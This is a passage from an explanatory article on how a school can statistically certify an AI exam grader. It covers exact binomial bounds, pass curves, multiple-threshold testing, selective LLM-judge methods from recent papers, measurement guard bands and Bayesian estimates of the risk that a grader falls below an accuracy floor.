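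This debate doesn't affect the school's audit, because a one-sided Wilson bound also allows one error in 50. But with 200 answers, the Wilson bound allows 13 errors, while the exact bound allows 12. A grader exactly at the floor makes 13 or fewer errors in 5.7% of such audits, slightly more than the 5% the school wanted. Thulin notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals because their coverage never drops below the stated level. The same reason applies to a contract that promises "at most 5%".

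The school can calculate the consumer's risk for a particular batch, as Dodge and Romig did. If the grader makes 21 errors on an exam of 200 answers, its accuracy is just below the floor, and an audit of 50 answers would turn up two or fewer of those errors 6.4% of the time. That is more than the 5% allowed at 95% confidence, so the limit is still one error. It would be two with the 10% consumer's risk that Dodge and Romig found most useful in practice.

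### What each side gains and loses

Engineers plot the chance of passing against true quality and call the result an *operating characteristic curve*, or pass curve. The next table gives five points on the curves for the school's original rule and the stricter one.

| True accuracy | Passes if five errors in 50 are allowed | Passes if one error in 50 is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 22% | 0.3% |
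| 0.90 | 62% | 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 96% | 28% |
| 0.97 | 99.6% | 56% |
| 0.99 | nearly 100% | 91% |

The students gain the most from the stricter rule, which almost never passes a grader whose accuracy is five points below the floor. This protection matters even more for graders just below the floor, because the original rule passes most of them.

The stricter rule often rejects good graders, which leaves teachers with more to mark. A grader with a true accuracy of 0.95 almost always passes the original rule but fails the stricter one 72% of the time. When it fails, teachers mark the other 150 answers as well as the sample. Dodge and Romig calculate the average work as the sample size plus the chance of failure times the remainder. By that formula, teachers would mark an average of 56 answers per exam under the original rule and 158 under the stricter one.

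Dodge and Romig also offered consumers a limit on the average defect rate after inspection. The limit exists because very bad batches nearly always fail, and people then correct them. Suppose the school audits every exam of 200 answers, corrects the errors it finds, and re-marks every exam that fails. However bad the grader is, the average error rate in the final marks cannot exceed about 4.8% under the original rule or 1.3% under the stricter one. A school that cares mainly about its average over many exams therefore has a decent argument for the original rule. The argument is weaker for a student whose own exam passed with too many errors, and it fails if the school audits the grader once and then leaves it alone for a year.

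### Perfect audits and larger ones

If the grader makes no errors at all, the calculation is very short. A grader at the floor A gets n answers right in a row with probability A^n, so the school needs

A^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(A).

This gives 29 answers for a 90% floor, 59 for 95% and 149 for 98%. Dividing 3 by the permitted error rate gives approximate values of 30, 60 and 150. Mohl and colleagues also use 59 for ruling out a 5% flaw rate when the human readers miss nothing.

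An audit of fewer than 29 answers cannot certify a 90% floor at this confidence level, even if the grader makes no errors. With 20 right out of 20, the lower bound is 86.1%. An audit of exactly 29 is also a poor choice for most graders, since a grader with a true accuracy of 95% grades 29 answers without an error only 23% of the time.

Larger audits allow a larger share of errors, and the margin between the measured target and the floor shrinks.

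| Answers audited | Errors allowed | Measured accuracy needed | Margin over the 90% floor | Passes at true accuracy 0.95 | Passes at true accuracy 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 100% | 10 points | 23% | 41% |
| 50 | 1 | 98% | 8 points | 28% | 56% |
| 100 | 4 | 96% | 6 points | 44% | 82% |
| 200 | 12 | 94% | 4 points | 80% | 99% |

With an audit of 200 answers, a grader exactly at the floor passes 3.2% of the time, and a grader with an accuracy of 0.85 passes less than 0.01% of the time. This protects students at least as well as the one-error rule, and a grader with an accuracy of 0.95 is almost three times as likely to pass as under that rule. Making the audit four times as large roughly halves the margin, because the scatter in measured accuracy is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

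The school can also use the pass curve to plan how many answers to audit. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, a guide from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, has the user choose a quality that should usually pass and one that should usually fail, and set an acceptable risk of a wrong decision for each. If the school wants a grader with 0.95 accuracy to pass nine times in ten and one with 0.90 accuracy to pass at most one time in 20, it needs to audit about 240 answers. Its whole exam has only 200, so it would have to collect audited answers from several exams before it let the grader work alone.

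### Keep a separate sample for measurement

These bounds assume that the audited answers are a random sample. Schools may be tempted to use answers that people have already corrected, which may not be random. In *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems*, Singla, Krishna and colleagues (2021) kept checking accuracy separate from correcting scores. The same sampling problem applies to today's much stronger scoring models.

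One study used a spoken language exam in which each test-taker answers six prompts and receives an overall score. Human raters could score only some of the responses, and an algorithm chose the ones where a correction was most likely to change someone's overall score. When people scored 40% of the responses, the accuracy of the overall scores rose from 64% to 87% for one of the models. Choosing the same number of responses at random raised it to only 78%.

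The researchers then drew a second sample to estimate the accuracy of the combined human and machine scores. They found that 200 responses were enough for stable estimates, and they reported the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. They did not reuse the first sample because the algorithm had picked those responses for their likely errors.

The school's exam shows how large the resulting mistake can be. Suppose the grader is right on 95% of the 124 easy answers and would be right on 75% of the 76 difficult ones, for an overall accuracy of 87%. If the school measured accuracy only on the difficult answers, which it sends to the teacher, it would get 75%, 20 points below the grader's accuracy on the answers it marks alone. If the school measured accuracy on those difficult answers after the teacher had corrected them, it would get 100%. A confidence bound would not correct either figure,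 because it accounts only for random sampling error.

Uneven sampling can still work if the school knows each answer's chance of selection. An answer with half the usual chance counts double. Mohl and colleagues weighted their results this way because they had deliberately given human reviewers extra transcripts that the scanners had flagged. Singla and colleagues' second sample was also uneven. It favoured test-takers for whom the model's scores were more certain, which can make the estimate vary less. But the Clopper-Pearson formula gives every answer the same weight, so it does not apply directly to such samples. For a school, a plain random sample is much easier to get right.

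### Good graders that fail

With an audit of 50 answers, the rule will fail a grader 72% of the time even if the grader is five points more accurate than required. An audit that small does not measure quality very well, so the school should not conclude from a failed audit that the grader is bad.

*Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (Blom, Stark and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more useful way to read such audits. In Australian Senate elections, machines scan the paper ballots and people help to turn the scans into digital votes. An audit compares a random sample of the ballots with the digital record. In the paper's example, 30 errors in 5,000 ballots give a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval of 0.41% to 0.86% for the true error rate. If the whole interval is below the error rate that could change the election result, the audit can stop. If the whole interval is above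 that rate, officials need to investigate and may have to re-examine every ballot. If the interval includes that rate, they check more ballots.

With 50 answers and 95% confidence in each direction, the school can certify a grader that makes at most one error. It can conclude that a grader is below the floor if it makes ten or more. If a grader makes two to nine errors, as most graders of middling quality will, the school can't draw either conclusion.

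The school can audit more answers, but it needs to plan for this in advance. If it repeated the 50-answer audit until the grader passed, a grader just under the floor would have a 16% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Blom and colleagues suggest splitting the permitted risk of passing a grader below the floor between the rounds, which gives 2.5% each for two rounds. The school would then pass a grader with no errors in the first 50 answers and fail one with five or more. If the grader made one to four errors, the school would audit another 50 answers and pass it if it made no more than four errors in all 100.

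This is the same idea as Dodge and Romig's "double sampling". A grader at the floor passes 2.7% of the time, slightly less often than under the one-error rule. A grader at 0.95 passes 44% of the time instead of 28%, and one at 0.97 passes 82% instead of 56%. Very accurate graders also need less auditing than with a fixed sample of 100. At 0.99, the school stops after the first 50 answers in about 60% of cases.

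Lowering the confidence level to 90% still allows only one error in 50 answers, because a grader at the floor makes two or fewer errors in 11.2% of audits, more than the 10% that this level permits. The school would have to go below 89% confidence to allow a second error.

A school could also make the grader more accurate by deferring more answers to human markers. To have a 90% chance of passing an audit that allows one error in 50 answers, the grader needs a true accuracy of about 98.9%. If the audit allows 12 errors in 200, it needs about 95.7%. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested seven language models on three educational datasets and found that, at a 5% error rate, the best result was marking 19.5% of the answers. A school that aims for 98.9% to pass a small audit may therefore have almost nothing left to automate, and would probably do better to use some of that human marking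 for a larger audit.

Certification is even harder when answers are clustered, with several responding to the same question. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies AI judges that decide whether other AI systems completed their tasks, with several attempts at each task. On real data, no method with a strict small-sample guarantee for clustered results certified any automation. The paper's own method, which resamples whole tasks and relies on an approximation, certified between 30% and 84% of the decisions. The exact bound for the school's audit holds exactly only if the 50 answers are independent. A version that allowed for several answers to each question could easily leave the school with no certified grader.

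### What 95% confidence leaves open

As with any confidence bound, the 95% describes how reliable the method is over repeated samples, so a lower bound of 90.9% does not mean there is a 95% probability that this grader's true accuracy is above 90.9%.

Suppose a school tests 100 graders for certification. Ninety have a true accuracy just under 0.90, and ten have a true accuracy of 0.97. The one-error rule passes about three of the 90 and between five and six of the ten. About 35% of the certified graders are then below the floor, even though the school used 95% confidence every time. If most of the 100 had been good, almost all of the certified graders would be good too. To give the probability that a particular certified grader is below the floor, the school would need to assume how common good graders are.

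Dodge and Romig avoided this problem by using the number of defects only to decide what to do next, not to "estimate" the quality of a batch. They judged the procedure by its results over many batches. A school can soundly use the bound in the same way, as a rule with known error rates rather than as a description of its grader.

Marks from a grader above the accuracy floor can still be unsafe for some purposes, such as comparing two teaching methods. LLM judges can have systematic biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and these can favour one group even when overall accuracy is high. In Arawjo's simulations, comparisons between groups based on an LLM judge's scores often showed differences that did not exist. For many measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk of such false differences was highest when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers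 often call "almost perfect". For right-or-wrong marks, better agreement reduced the risk but did not remove it.

The bound applies only to the grader the school audited, with the same instructions. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two university computer science exams, advises against deploying a grader based on its measured accuracy with a single prompt. The study found a case where a grader marked students' work far too harshly, which a test with only one prompt would have missed. If the school rewords the grader's instructions after a successful audit, it has to start again with full checking.

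## Choose which answers to automate without losing the guarantee

The confidence bound is guaranteed to hold only if the school chose which answers to automate before it saw the audit results. People often use the audit to make that choice. They try several confidence thresholds, check how accurate the grader was above each one, and keep the loosest threshold that passes, because it automates the most answers. Each extra threshold they try adds another chance that one passes by luck, so a bound that is reliable for a single threshold chosen in advance can be unreliable for the one they keep.

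### How a search finds lucky thresholds

Suppose the school audits 200 random answers and sorts them by the grader's confidence. It considers three confidence thresholds, which keep the top 50 answers, the top 100, or all 200. With a 90% accuracy floor and a 95% statistical confidence level, the exact bound allows at most 1, 4 and 12 errors respectively.

Now suppose the grader's confidence doesn't predict its accuracy, and its true accuracy is just under 90% above every threshold. Any approval is then a false acceptance. This grader passes the three tests 3.4%, 2.4% and 3.2% of the time, each within the permitted 5%, but it passes at least one of them 6.9% of the time.

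The increase is fairly small because the three samples overlap, so a grader that scores well by luck on the first 50 answers often does so on the first 100 too. The risk grows much faster when the samples don't overlap. For example, if the 50-answer audit is repeated with new answers each time, a grader just under the floor has a 16% chance of passing at least one of five attempts.

### Two ways to pay for the search

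One remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the thresholds, which is called a Bonferroni correction. It works however much the tests overlap, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With three thresholds, each test gets a third of the 5%, and the errors allowed fall to 0, 3 and 10. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses this kind of correction for a classifier that abstains when its confidence is low.

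The other remedy is *fixed-sequence testing*. The school tests the strictest threshold first, using the full 5%. As long as the grader passes, the school moves to the next strictest threshold, again at 5%. At the first failure, the school stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

The school does not have to divide the risk among the thresholds. It can end up with a threshold at which the grader's true accuracy is below the floor only if it approved the first such threshold in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

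The next table compares the rules on three graders. The first is the one just under the floor. The second is 95% accurate, but its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, so it is 95% accurate above every confidence threshold. The third is also about 95% accurate overall, but it is more accurate when it is more confident. It is right on 99.5% of its 50 most confident answers, 97% of the next 50, and 92% of the other 100.

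| Rule | Errors allowed in 50, 100 and 200 | Approves any threshold for the grader under the floor | Approves all 200 answers, worthless confidence | Approves all 200 answers, useful confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with no correction | 1, 4, 12 | 6.9% | 80% | 82% |
| Divide the risk by three | 0, 3, 10 | 1.8% | 58% | 62% |
| Fixed sequence, strictest first | 1, 4, 12 | 3.4% | 22% | 80% |

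Fixed-sequence testing has almost no drawback when the grader's confidence is informative, since a grader that is right on 99.5% of its most confident answers nearly always passes the first test. If the confidence is uninformative, the first test is hard to pass, because 50 answers are too few to certify most graders at 95%. Dividing the risk then works better, as long as there are only a few thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each test would get a risk of 0.05%, the school could allow only 7 errors in 200, and a grader with a true accuracy of 0.95 would pass 21% of the time.

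### "Trust or Escalate"

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024; ICLR 2025) applied fixed-sequence testing to LLM judges, and most later work on the problem builds on this paper. Each judge compares two responses to the same request and predicts which one people prefer. It gives a verdict only if its confidence is at least a threshold λ, and otherwise abstains.

The user chooses a limit α on the rate of disagreement with people, and a permitted error rate δ. The method then promises that

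P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. As with any confidence bound, that probability refers to the sample, here the human-labelled items used to choose the threshold (the calibration set). This is a promise for most calibration samples, and it is stronger than a promise that the disagreement rate is acceptable on average.

For each threshold, the method counts the calibration items on which the judge's confidence meets the threshold, and the disagreements among them. It uses these two counts to calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. This is the exact binomial bound, stated for errors instead of correct answers. The search starts at a strict threshold, such as 0.999, and loosens it step by step. The method chooses the loosest threshold such that the bound is at most α at that threshold and at every stricter one tested.

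Like a perfect audit, the first test needs at least 22 items when α and δ are both 10%. A school would do better to start at a threshold that keeps a few dozen answers, and to choose that threshold before looking at the marks.

The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leads the judge to abstain more often. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 was overconfident, both when they used its probability for the chosen response and when they asked it to state its confidence. They got a better measure by showing the judge a few examples of one person's preferences and asking it to predict that person's verdict. They repeated this for five people and averaged the predictions. On one benchmark, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 22 percentage points to 10.

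#### The cascade of judges

To save money, the method can try a cheap judge first and pass an item to a more expensive one only if the cheap judge abstains. It calibrates the first judge's threshold on the whole calibration set, and each later judge's threshold only on the items that all earlier judges left undecided.

Each judge gets an equal share of the permitted risk, so with three judges and a δ of 10%, each gets 3.3%. A Bonferroni correction divides risk the same way, but here the division is across three judges instead of hundreds of thresholds. If every judge's disagreement rate is within α, the cascade's rate is too, because it is a weighted average of theirs. The smaller share of risk makes each judge's test harder to pass, so a judge with a perfect record needs 33 items to certify 90% agreement, rather than 22.

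Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on TL;DR, a dataset of online posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers set a target of 90% agreement with people and a δ of 0.1, used 500 calibration items, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Judge | Items judged | Runs that met the 90% target |
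|---|---|---|---|
| Judge everything | GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Accept when confidence is at least 0.9 | GPT-4 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Point estimate | Mistral-7B | 5.6% | 54.7% |
| Point estimate | GPT-3.5 | 9.4% | 79.0% |
| Point estimate | GPT-4 | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the exact bound | All three | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The point-estimate method picks the loosest threshold at which measured disagreement in the calibration set is below 10%. This leaves no margin, so the method should meet the target about half the time, which fits GPT-4's success rate of 47.5%. The cascade judged almost as many items as GPT-4 did with the point estimate, and met the target almost twice as often. GPT-4 made only 43.5% of the cascade's verdicts.

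The results on two other datasets were similar. On Chatbot Arena, which collects people's comparisons of chatbot replies, the cascade met a target of 85% in 91.0% of runs and judged 63.2% of the items. On Auto-J, it met a target of 80% in 90.2% of runs and judged 42.6% of the items. A cascade without GPT-4, with a target of 80% on Chatbot Arena, judged 68.3% of the items for about an eighth of what GPT-4 would have cost on all of them. The models in these cascades are now several generations old, and current ones would probably abstain less, but the statistical procedure does not depend on the model.

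The items on which the judges abstained were also harder for people. In a sample of Chatbot Arena comparisons, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on those items, compared with 90.2% on the items the cascade judged. If a school defers answers this way, its teachers will probably disagree more about those answers too.

### When confident answers are not more accurate

Jung and colleagues justify their search by assuming that disagreement tends to rise as the threshold is relaxed. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that this is often false. They plotted GPT-4's agreement with people against its confidence and found that agreement sometimes fell as confidence rose.

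The confidence a judge states in words can be even worse. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) gave a recent OpenAI model descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and asked it to predict how often each side would come up. When the model had no information about a die's bias, its average confidence was 91 out of 100. When it had a strong description, its predictions were almost perfect, but its average confidence was only 15.

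Fixed-sequence testing can still work in this case, because the argument about the first bad threshold does not require accuracy to fall steadily as the threshold loosens. It requires only that the school fixes the order of the tests in advance and stops at the first failure. The argument also fills a gap in the proof in "Trust or Escalate", which shows that the bound holds at one fixed threshold, then applies it to a threshold that the search picked using the same data.

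The school loses automation when fixed-sequence testing fails the grader at the first step. Suppose the grader's 50 highest-confidence answers include several like the one in which the student just asked for full marks, so that its accuracy is 85% on those 50 and 97% on the other 150, or 94% overall. An audit of all 200 answers would approve the grader more than half the time, but fixed-sequence testing fails it at the first step in 99.7% of audits. This protects students from the grader's errors, but teachers then have to mark every answer themselves.

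#### Training a better measure of confidence

Jin and colleagues try to prevent such failures by learning a better measure of confidence. They run the judge with many different sets of example preferences, and train a small neural network to turn the resulting probabilities into one score. The training compares pairs of items, one on which the judge agreed with people and one on which it did not. It penalises the network unless the first item scores higher by at least a certain margin. A wide margin separates the two kinds of item more clearly but is harder to achieve, so the training adjusts the margin as it goes. (This margin is a gap between confidence scores, unlike the margin between a target and the floor.)

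The network's scores then go into the same cascade and test, so the guarantee still holds for most calibration samples. The paper's new theorem is about how often the network will put a new pair of items in the wrong order, not about this guarantee.

The researchers tested two cascades on four datasets, with a target of 85% agreement and a δ of 0.1, which means at least 90% of runs should meet the target. Between 37.0% and 90.8% of runs met it with the original confidence measure, and between 42.8% and 94.8% did with the new one. The new measure was better in all eight settings, but it reached 90% in only two, the same number as the original. It also needs about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset, six times the size of the calibration set. A school with that many marked answers could run a very large audit instead.

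Poorly ordered confidence, to which Jin and colleagues attribute the original method's low success rates, cannot fully explain them. In one setting, a cascade that used the judges' plain probabilities accepted 58.6% of the items and met the target in none of 1,000 runs. This would be practically impossible, however badly the confidence was ordered, if the calibration and test items were random draws from one pool and the search stopped at the first failure. Perhaps the two sets of items differed or the search continued past a failed threshold, either of which would break the guarantee.

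#### Choosing among several candidates

A judge's confidence ranks its answers less reliably when it has to pick the best of many responses, because the judge spreads its probability over all of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured how often a stricter threshold gave lower agreement than a looser one. For one large judge on TL;DR, this happened in 14% of threshold comparisons with 5 candidates and 34% with 20.

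Their method has two stages. In the first, the judge ranks the candidates for each calibration item, and the researchers note the rank of the response people preferred. With 199 calibration items and a 10% error limit, they would sort these ranks and take the 180th smallest. If that rank is 3, the shortlist for every new item is the judge's top three. In the second stage, the judge picks one response from the shortlist if its lead over the runner-up is large enough, and abstains otherwise. The researchers set the required lead using fixed-sequence testing with the exact bound.

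The two stages have different kinds of guarantee. The shortlist contains the preferred response at least 90% of the time on average over calibration samples. In the second stage, the guarantee is that for most calibration samples, the pick is right at least 90% of the time when the preferred response is on the shortlist. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall target of 81%.

Li and colleagues state that this combined guarantee holds for most calibration samples, but this requires the extra assumption that the shortlist is at least as reliable on the items the judge accepts as on the rest. Even then, the shortlist's guarantee is an average over calibration samples, so a particular sample can produce a less reliable shortlist. The shortlist can only grow by whole candidates, so it will often be more than 90% reliable, which gives some protection.

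In tests with 10 candidates and a δ of 0.1, the two-stage method met the 81% target in 90.4% to 97.1% of runs and judged 34% to 72% of the items. Single-stage versions met it in 47.6% to 79.3% of runs and judged 21% to 58%. The improvement is large and consistent, but the single-stage results again raise doubt about whether the fixed-sequence test was run correctly, since a correct test should have judged fewer items rather than missed its target so often.

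### Looking for evidence before deferring

A grader may be unsure because it lacks a fact it could look up. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) built a judge of factual answers that can search the web before it abstains. It first judges from memory. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it reads the top three search results and judges again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it abstains.

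The experiments used four sets of general-knowledge questions, with 1,000 calibration items from each. On NQ-Open, with an error limit of 20%, a mid-sized judge accepted 7% of the answers when it relied on memory and 82% when it could search. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, searching raised the share from 5% to 74%. In both cases the average error rate was 18%.

With two thresholds, however, there are far more combinations to search. If every calibration item has a different uncertainty score, each threshold has 1,000 candidates, which makes a million pairs. The main results come from trying all the pairs and keeping the one that accepts the most answers, with no correction for the search. The exact bound in those results gives a guarantee for most calibration samples only if the pair was fixed in advance.

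Badshah and colleagues also report a version with a Bonferroni correction, and its guarantee does cover the pair that the search picks. With a million pairs, the correction limits each test's permitted risk to 5 in 100 million. It reduced the share of accepted answers from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, but only from 100% to 93% on TriviaQA, an easier set.

The researchers point out that the correction is far too strict, because neighbouring pairs of thresholds accept almost the same answers. They also note that error rates stayed within the limit without it. That is encouraging, but those rates are averages over 100 random splits, while the guarantee concerns how many individual splits exceed the limit. The rates also depend on the accuracy of another language model, which marked answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers.

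Fixed-sequence testing would be a less conservative correction. A school could choose a path through the pairs in advance, for example by loosening both thresholds together in equal steps, and test each pair along it at the full 5% instead of dividing the 5% among a million tests. The chosen path might miss the best pair.

### A promise about the average

Some users care more about the average error rate than about the risk in any one calibration sample. For them, *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, ICML 2026) offers a method for LLM judges that compare two responses. These judges often favour whichever response comes first, so the method shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities. If the average is close to one half, the judge is either undecided or swayed by the order, and it abstains.

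To set the threshold, the method keeps a running total over the calibration items that the judge would accept. With an error limit of 10%, each correct verdict subtracts 0.1 and each wrong one adds 0.9. The method takes the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. At that threshold, the number of errors is at least one below a tenth of the accepted items, which allows 4 errors in 50, 9 in 100 and 19 in 200. The exact bound allows 1, 4 and 12 errors for the same numbers of items.

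These looser limits let the judge accept more, but they are weak protection against a bad calibration sample. If the school applied them to a single audit of 200 answers, a grader just under the 90% floor would pass 47% of the time, compared with 3.2% under the exact bound.

Badshah and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks with four judges, using 1,000 calibration items and 1,000 random splits. At an error limit of 10%, the average error rate in every case was between 9.7% and 9.9%. The share of items judged ranged from 24.6% for the smallest judge on the hardest benchmark to 98.3% for a larger judge on the easiest. The rule with no correction sometimes exceeded the limit even on average, with error rates of up to 12.4%. It also accepted fewer items in most cases, though part of the difference comes from its cruder measure of confidence.

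With an average this close to the limit, many individual runs must have exceeded it. When the judge accepts about half of the 1,000 test items, random variation in those items alone gives the error rate a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. With an average of 9.8%, roughly 44% of runs would then exceed 10%. That may be acceptable to a company that runs hundreds of separate evaluations, but probably not to a school that calibrates its grader once a year.

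The guarantee about the average also requires stronger assumptions than the paper's theorem states. The theorem assumes only that the calibration and test items are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. But the proof treats a new item as interchangeable with the calibration items even after the calibration items alone have determined the threshold.

Suppose a judge's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, and it is wrong on 20% of items at every threshold. With a limit of 10%, it should never pass. Yet in about 16% of calibration runs, a lucky streak among the most confident items brings the total down to −1 at some threshold. The items the judge then accepts have an average error rate of 20%, twice the limit. Fixed-sequence testing at 95% confidence, starting with the 29 most confident items and allowing no errors among them, would approve this judge in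 only about 0.2% of runs. The judges in the experiments had informative confidence scores, which is probably why their average error rates stayed within the limit.

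## Calculate the stricter target from the spread expected in the next batch

A school that protects a 90% floor with a 95% target has probably chosen the five-point margin because it sounds sensible. It could instead calculate the margin from how much risk it will accept and how far its results could vary by chance. Testing laboratories already do this when they decide whether a product meets a legal or technical limit.

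### Guard bands

Suppose a drinks can has to withstand a pressure of 490 kilopascals. No pressure gauge is perfect, so a can that appears to burst at 491 may have burst at 489. A cautious laboratory therefore accepts a product only if its measurement clears the limit by a set margin, called the *guard band*. The international guide to calculating it is *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106, 2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML).

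Without a guard band, an item measured exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of violating it. Schneider and colleagues got the same figure for a grader with no margin. A common rule is to set the guard band at two standard uncertainties, where the standard uncertainty is the standard deviation of the true value, given the measurement. If errors follow a bell curve, an accepted item then has at most a 2.3% chance of violating the limit, and only items that barely pass have a chance that high.

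A guard band can also protect the person being tested. In one of the guide's examples, the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h. Their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, so they issue a ticket only for readings of 107 km/h or more.

Moving the acceptance limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires more precise measurement. In another example from the guide, with no guard band, making the measurement five times as precise cuts false acceptances from about 0.1% of items to 0.04%, and false rejections from 1.5% to 0.07%. To measure more precisely, a school needs a larger audit.

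### The risk to one item and the average over all items

The OIML guide distinguishes the risk for a particular accepted item from the average risk over everything a factory makes. Its main example is a machine that produces 1,500-ohm resistors, 90% of which are within the permitted 0.2 ohms of that value. The factory measures each resistor with a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms and accepts it if the measurement is within 0.18 ohms of 1,500. Out of every 100 resistors, the factory accepts 84, one of which is bad, and throws away seven good ones.

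The risk is much higher than that average for resistors near the edge. By the guide's formulas, a resistor that measures exactly 0.18 ohms too high has a 16% chance of being outside the permitted range. Someone who buys that one resistor has reason to care about this higher risk, even if a customer who buys thousands may care only about the average.

The cost of a low average risk can be surprisingly high. A maker of ball bearings in the guide has 4.2% defective bearings and wants to ship no more than 0.1%. The necessary guard band makes it reject 7.5% of its production even though those bearings are good. (The guide describes this as 75 of every 1,000 bearings that fail inspection, but its formula gives 75 of every 1,000 bearings made. Good bearings are about two thirds of the rejects.)

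### The probability that true accuracy is below the floor

The risk for one grader is the probability that its true accuracy is below 90%, given its audit result. The school can use Bayes' theorem to combine that result with how likely each accuracy was beforehand. For each possible accuracy p, the school multiplies its prior probability by the probability that a grader with that accuracy would produce the observed result, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

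The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k right answers out of n, the probability of each accuracy is then proportional to

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

This is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. With 47 right out of 50, the parameters are 48 and 4, and BETA.DIST(0.9, 48, 4, TRUE) in a spreadsheet returns 0.236, so the grader has a 24% chance of being below the floor even though its measured accuracy was 94%. With 49 right, the chance is 3.1%.

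Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior work well for small AI evaluations. They describe the exact confidence interval as the same calculation with the prior removed. The two methods give similar figures for the school, though they measure different probabilities. A grader exactly at the floor would get 49 or more right 3.4% of the time, while the Bayesian probability that a grader with 49 right is below the floor is 3.1%.

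A larger audit needs a smaller margin, as with confidence bounds. If the grader gets 188 out of 200 right, its measured accuracy is again 94%, but the chance that its true accuracy is below the floor is only 3.1%.

*LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, shows laboratories how to do such calculations in a spreadsheet with a bell curve. This is a poor method for the school because it understates the risk. At 47 right out of 50, a bell curve with the usual standard deviation gives a risk of 12%, half the Beta figure. At 49 right, it gives 0.003%, which is about a thousand times too low.

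The difference between individual and average risk is large here too. Under a uniform prior, all 51 possible audit results are equally likely, and on average 23% of the graders that pass the school's original rule of at least 45 right answers are below the floor. A grader that gets exactly 45 right has a 60% probability of being below it.

### How much the prior matters

A uniform prior on the grader's accuracy implies a 90% chance that the grader is below the floor before anyone has checked an answer. It also makes an accuracy of 10% as likely as one of 95%. Few schools with those beliefs would consider buying a grader.

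The next table compares it with three other priors. The second and third are Beta distributions equivalent to having seen the grader get 17 and 19 of 20 earlier answers right, respectively. The last is the pool from the certification example, in which nine in ten graders are just under the floor and the rest are at 97%.

| Prior | Chance of being below the floor before the audit | After 47 right out of 50 | After 49 right out of 50 |
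|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 90% | 24% | 3.1% |
| Like 17 right out of 20 | 71% | 30% | 7.6% |
| Like 19 right out of 20 | 14% | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| Nine in ten just under the floor | 90% | 91% | 43% |

A sceptic who sees 49 right answers and an optimist who sees 47 both end up with a risk of 7.6%. The difference between the first and last rows is more worrying. Both start with a risk of 90%, but after 49 right answers it is 3.1% under the uniform prior and 43% in the pool. Most of the bad graders under the uniform prior are far below the floor, so an audit of 50 easily rules them out. All the bad graders in the pool are only slightly below the floor, where a small audit can hardly tell them from good ones.

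The main objection to Bayesian margins is that they depend on the prior. A company that wants to sell its grader can choose a favourable prior, and the school may not notice. The OIML guide says that priors often come from earlier measurements of similar items. This works well for a factory that has measured thousands of resistors, but a school with one grader and two old audits has much less data. It would be sensible to calculate the risk under several priors and to audit more answers if the priors lead to different decisions.

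### Predicting the next audit

The school may also want to know how likely the grader is to fail its next audit. If p were known, the binomial formula would give the answer. Since it is not, the school averages the binomial probability over the Beta distribution from the last audit. With parameters a and b, the chance of exactly j right answers out of the next m is

∫ C(m, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(m − j) × p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) / B(a, b) dp,

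where the integral runs from 0 to 1, and B(a, b) is the constant that makes the Beta probabilities add up to one. Collecting the powers of p and 1 − p gives another integral of the same kind, so the result is

C(m, j) × B(a + j, b + m − j) / B(a, b).

This is the Beta-Binomial distribution. When a and b are whole numbers, B(a, b) = (a − 1)! × (b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!.

After 47 right out of 50, a is 48 and b is 4. The chance that the grader gets all of the next 50 right is

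(48 × 49 × 50 × 51) / (98 × 99 × 100 × 101) = 6.1%.

The chances of 49, 48, 47, 46 and 45 right are 12.6%, 16.1%, 16.3%, 14.2% and 11.3%. Including the chance of 50 right, the probability of passing is 76.6%, so the grader has a 23.4% chance of failing its next audit. If the school had assumed that the true accuracy was exactly 94%, it would have calculated a 7.8% chance of failing.

If the grader gets 49 right, a is 50 and b is 2. The six passing results have probabilities of 25.2%, 25.5%, 19.1%, 12.6%, 7.7% and 4.5%, and the risk of failing is 5.3%. The shortcut is much worse here, because a grader with a true accuracy of exactly 98% would fail only 0.05% of the time.

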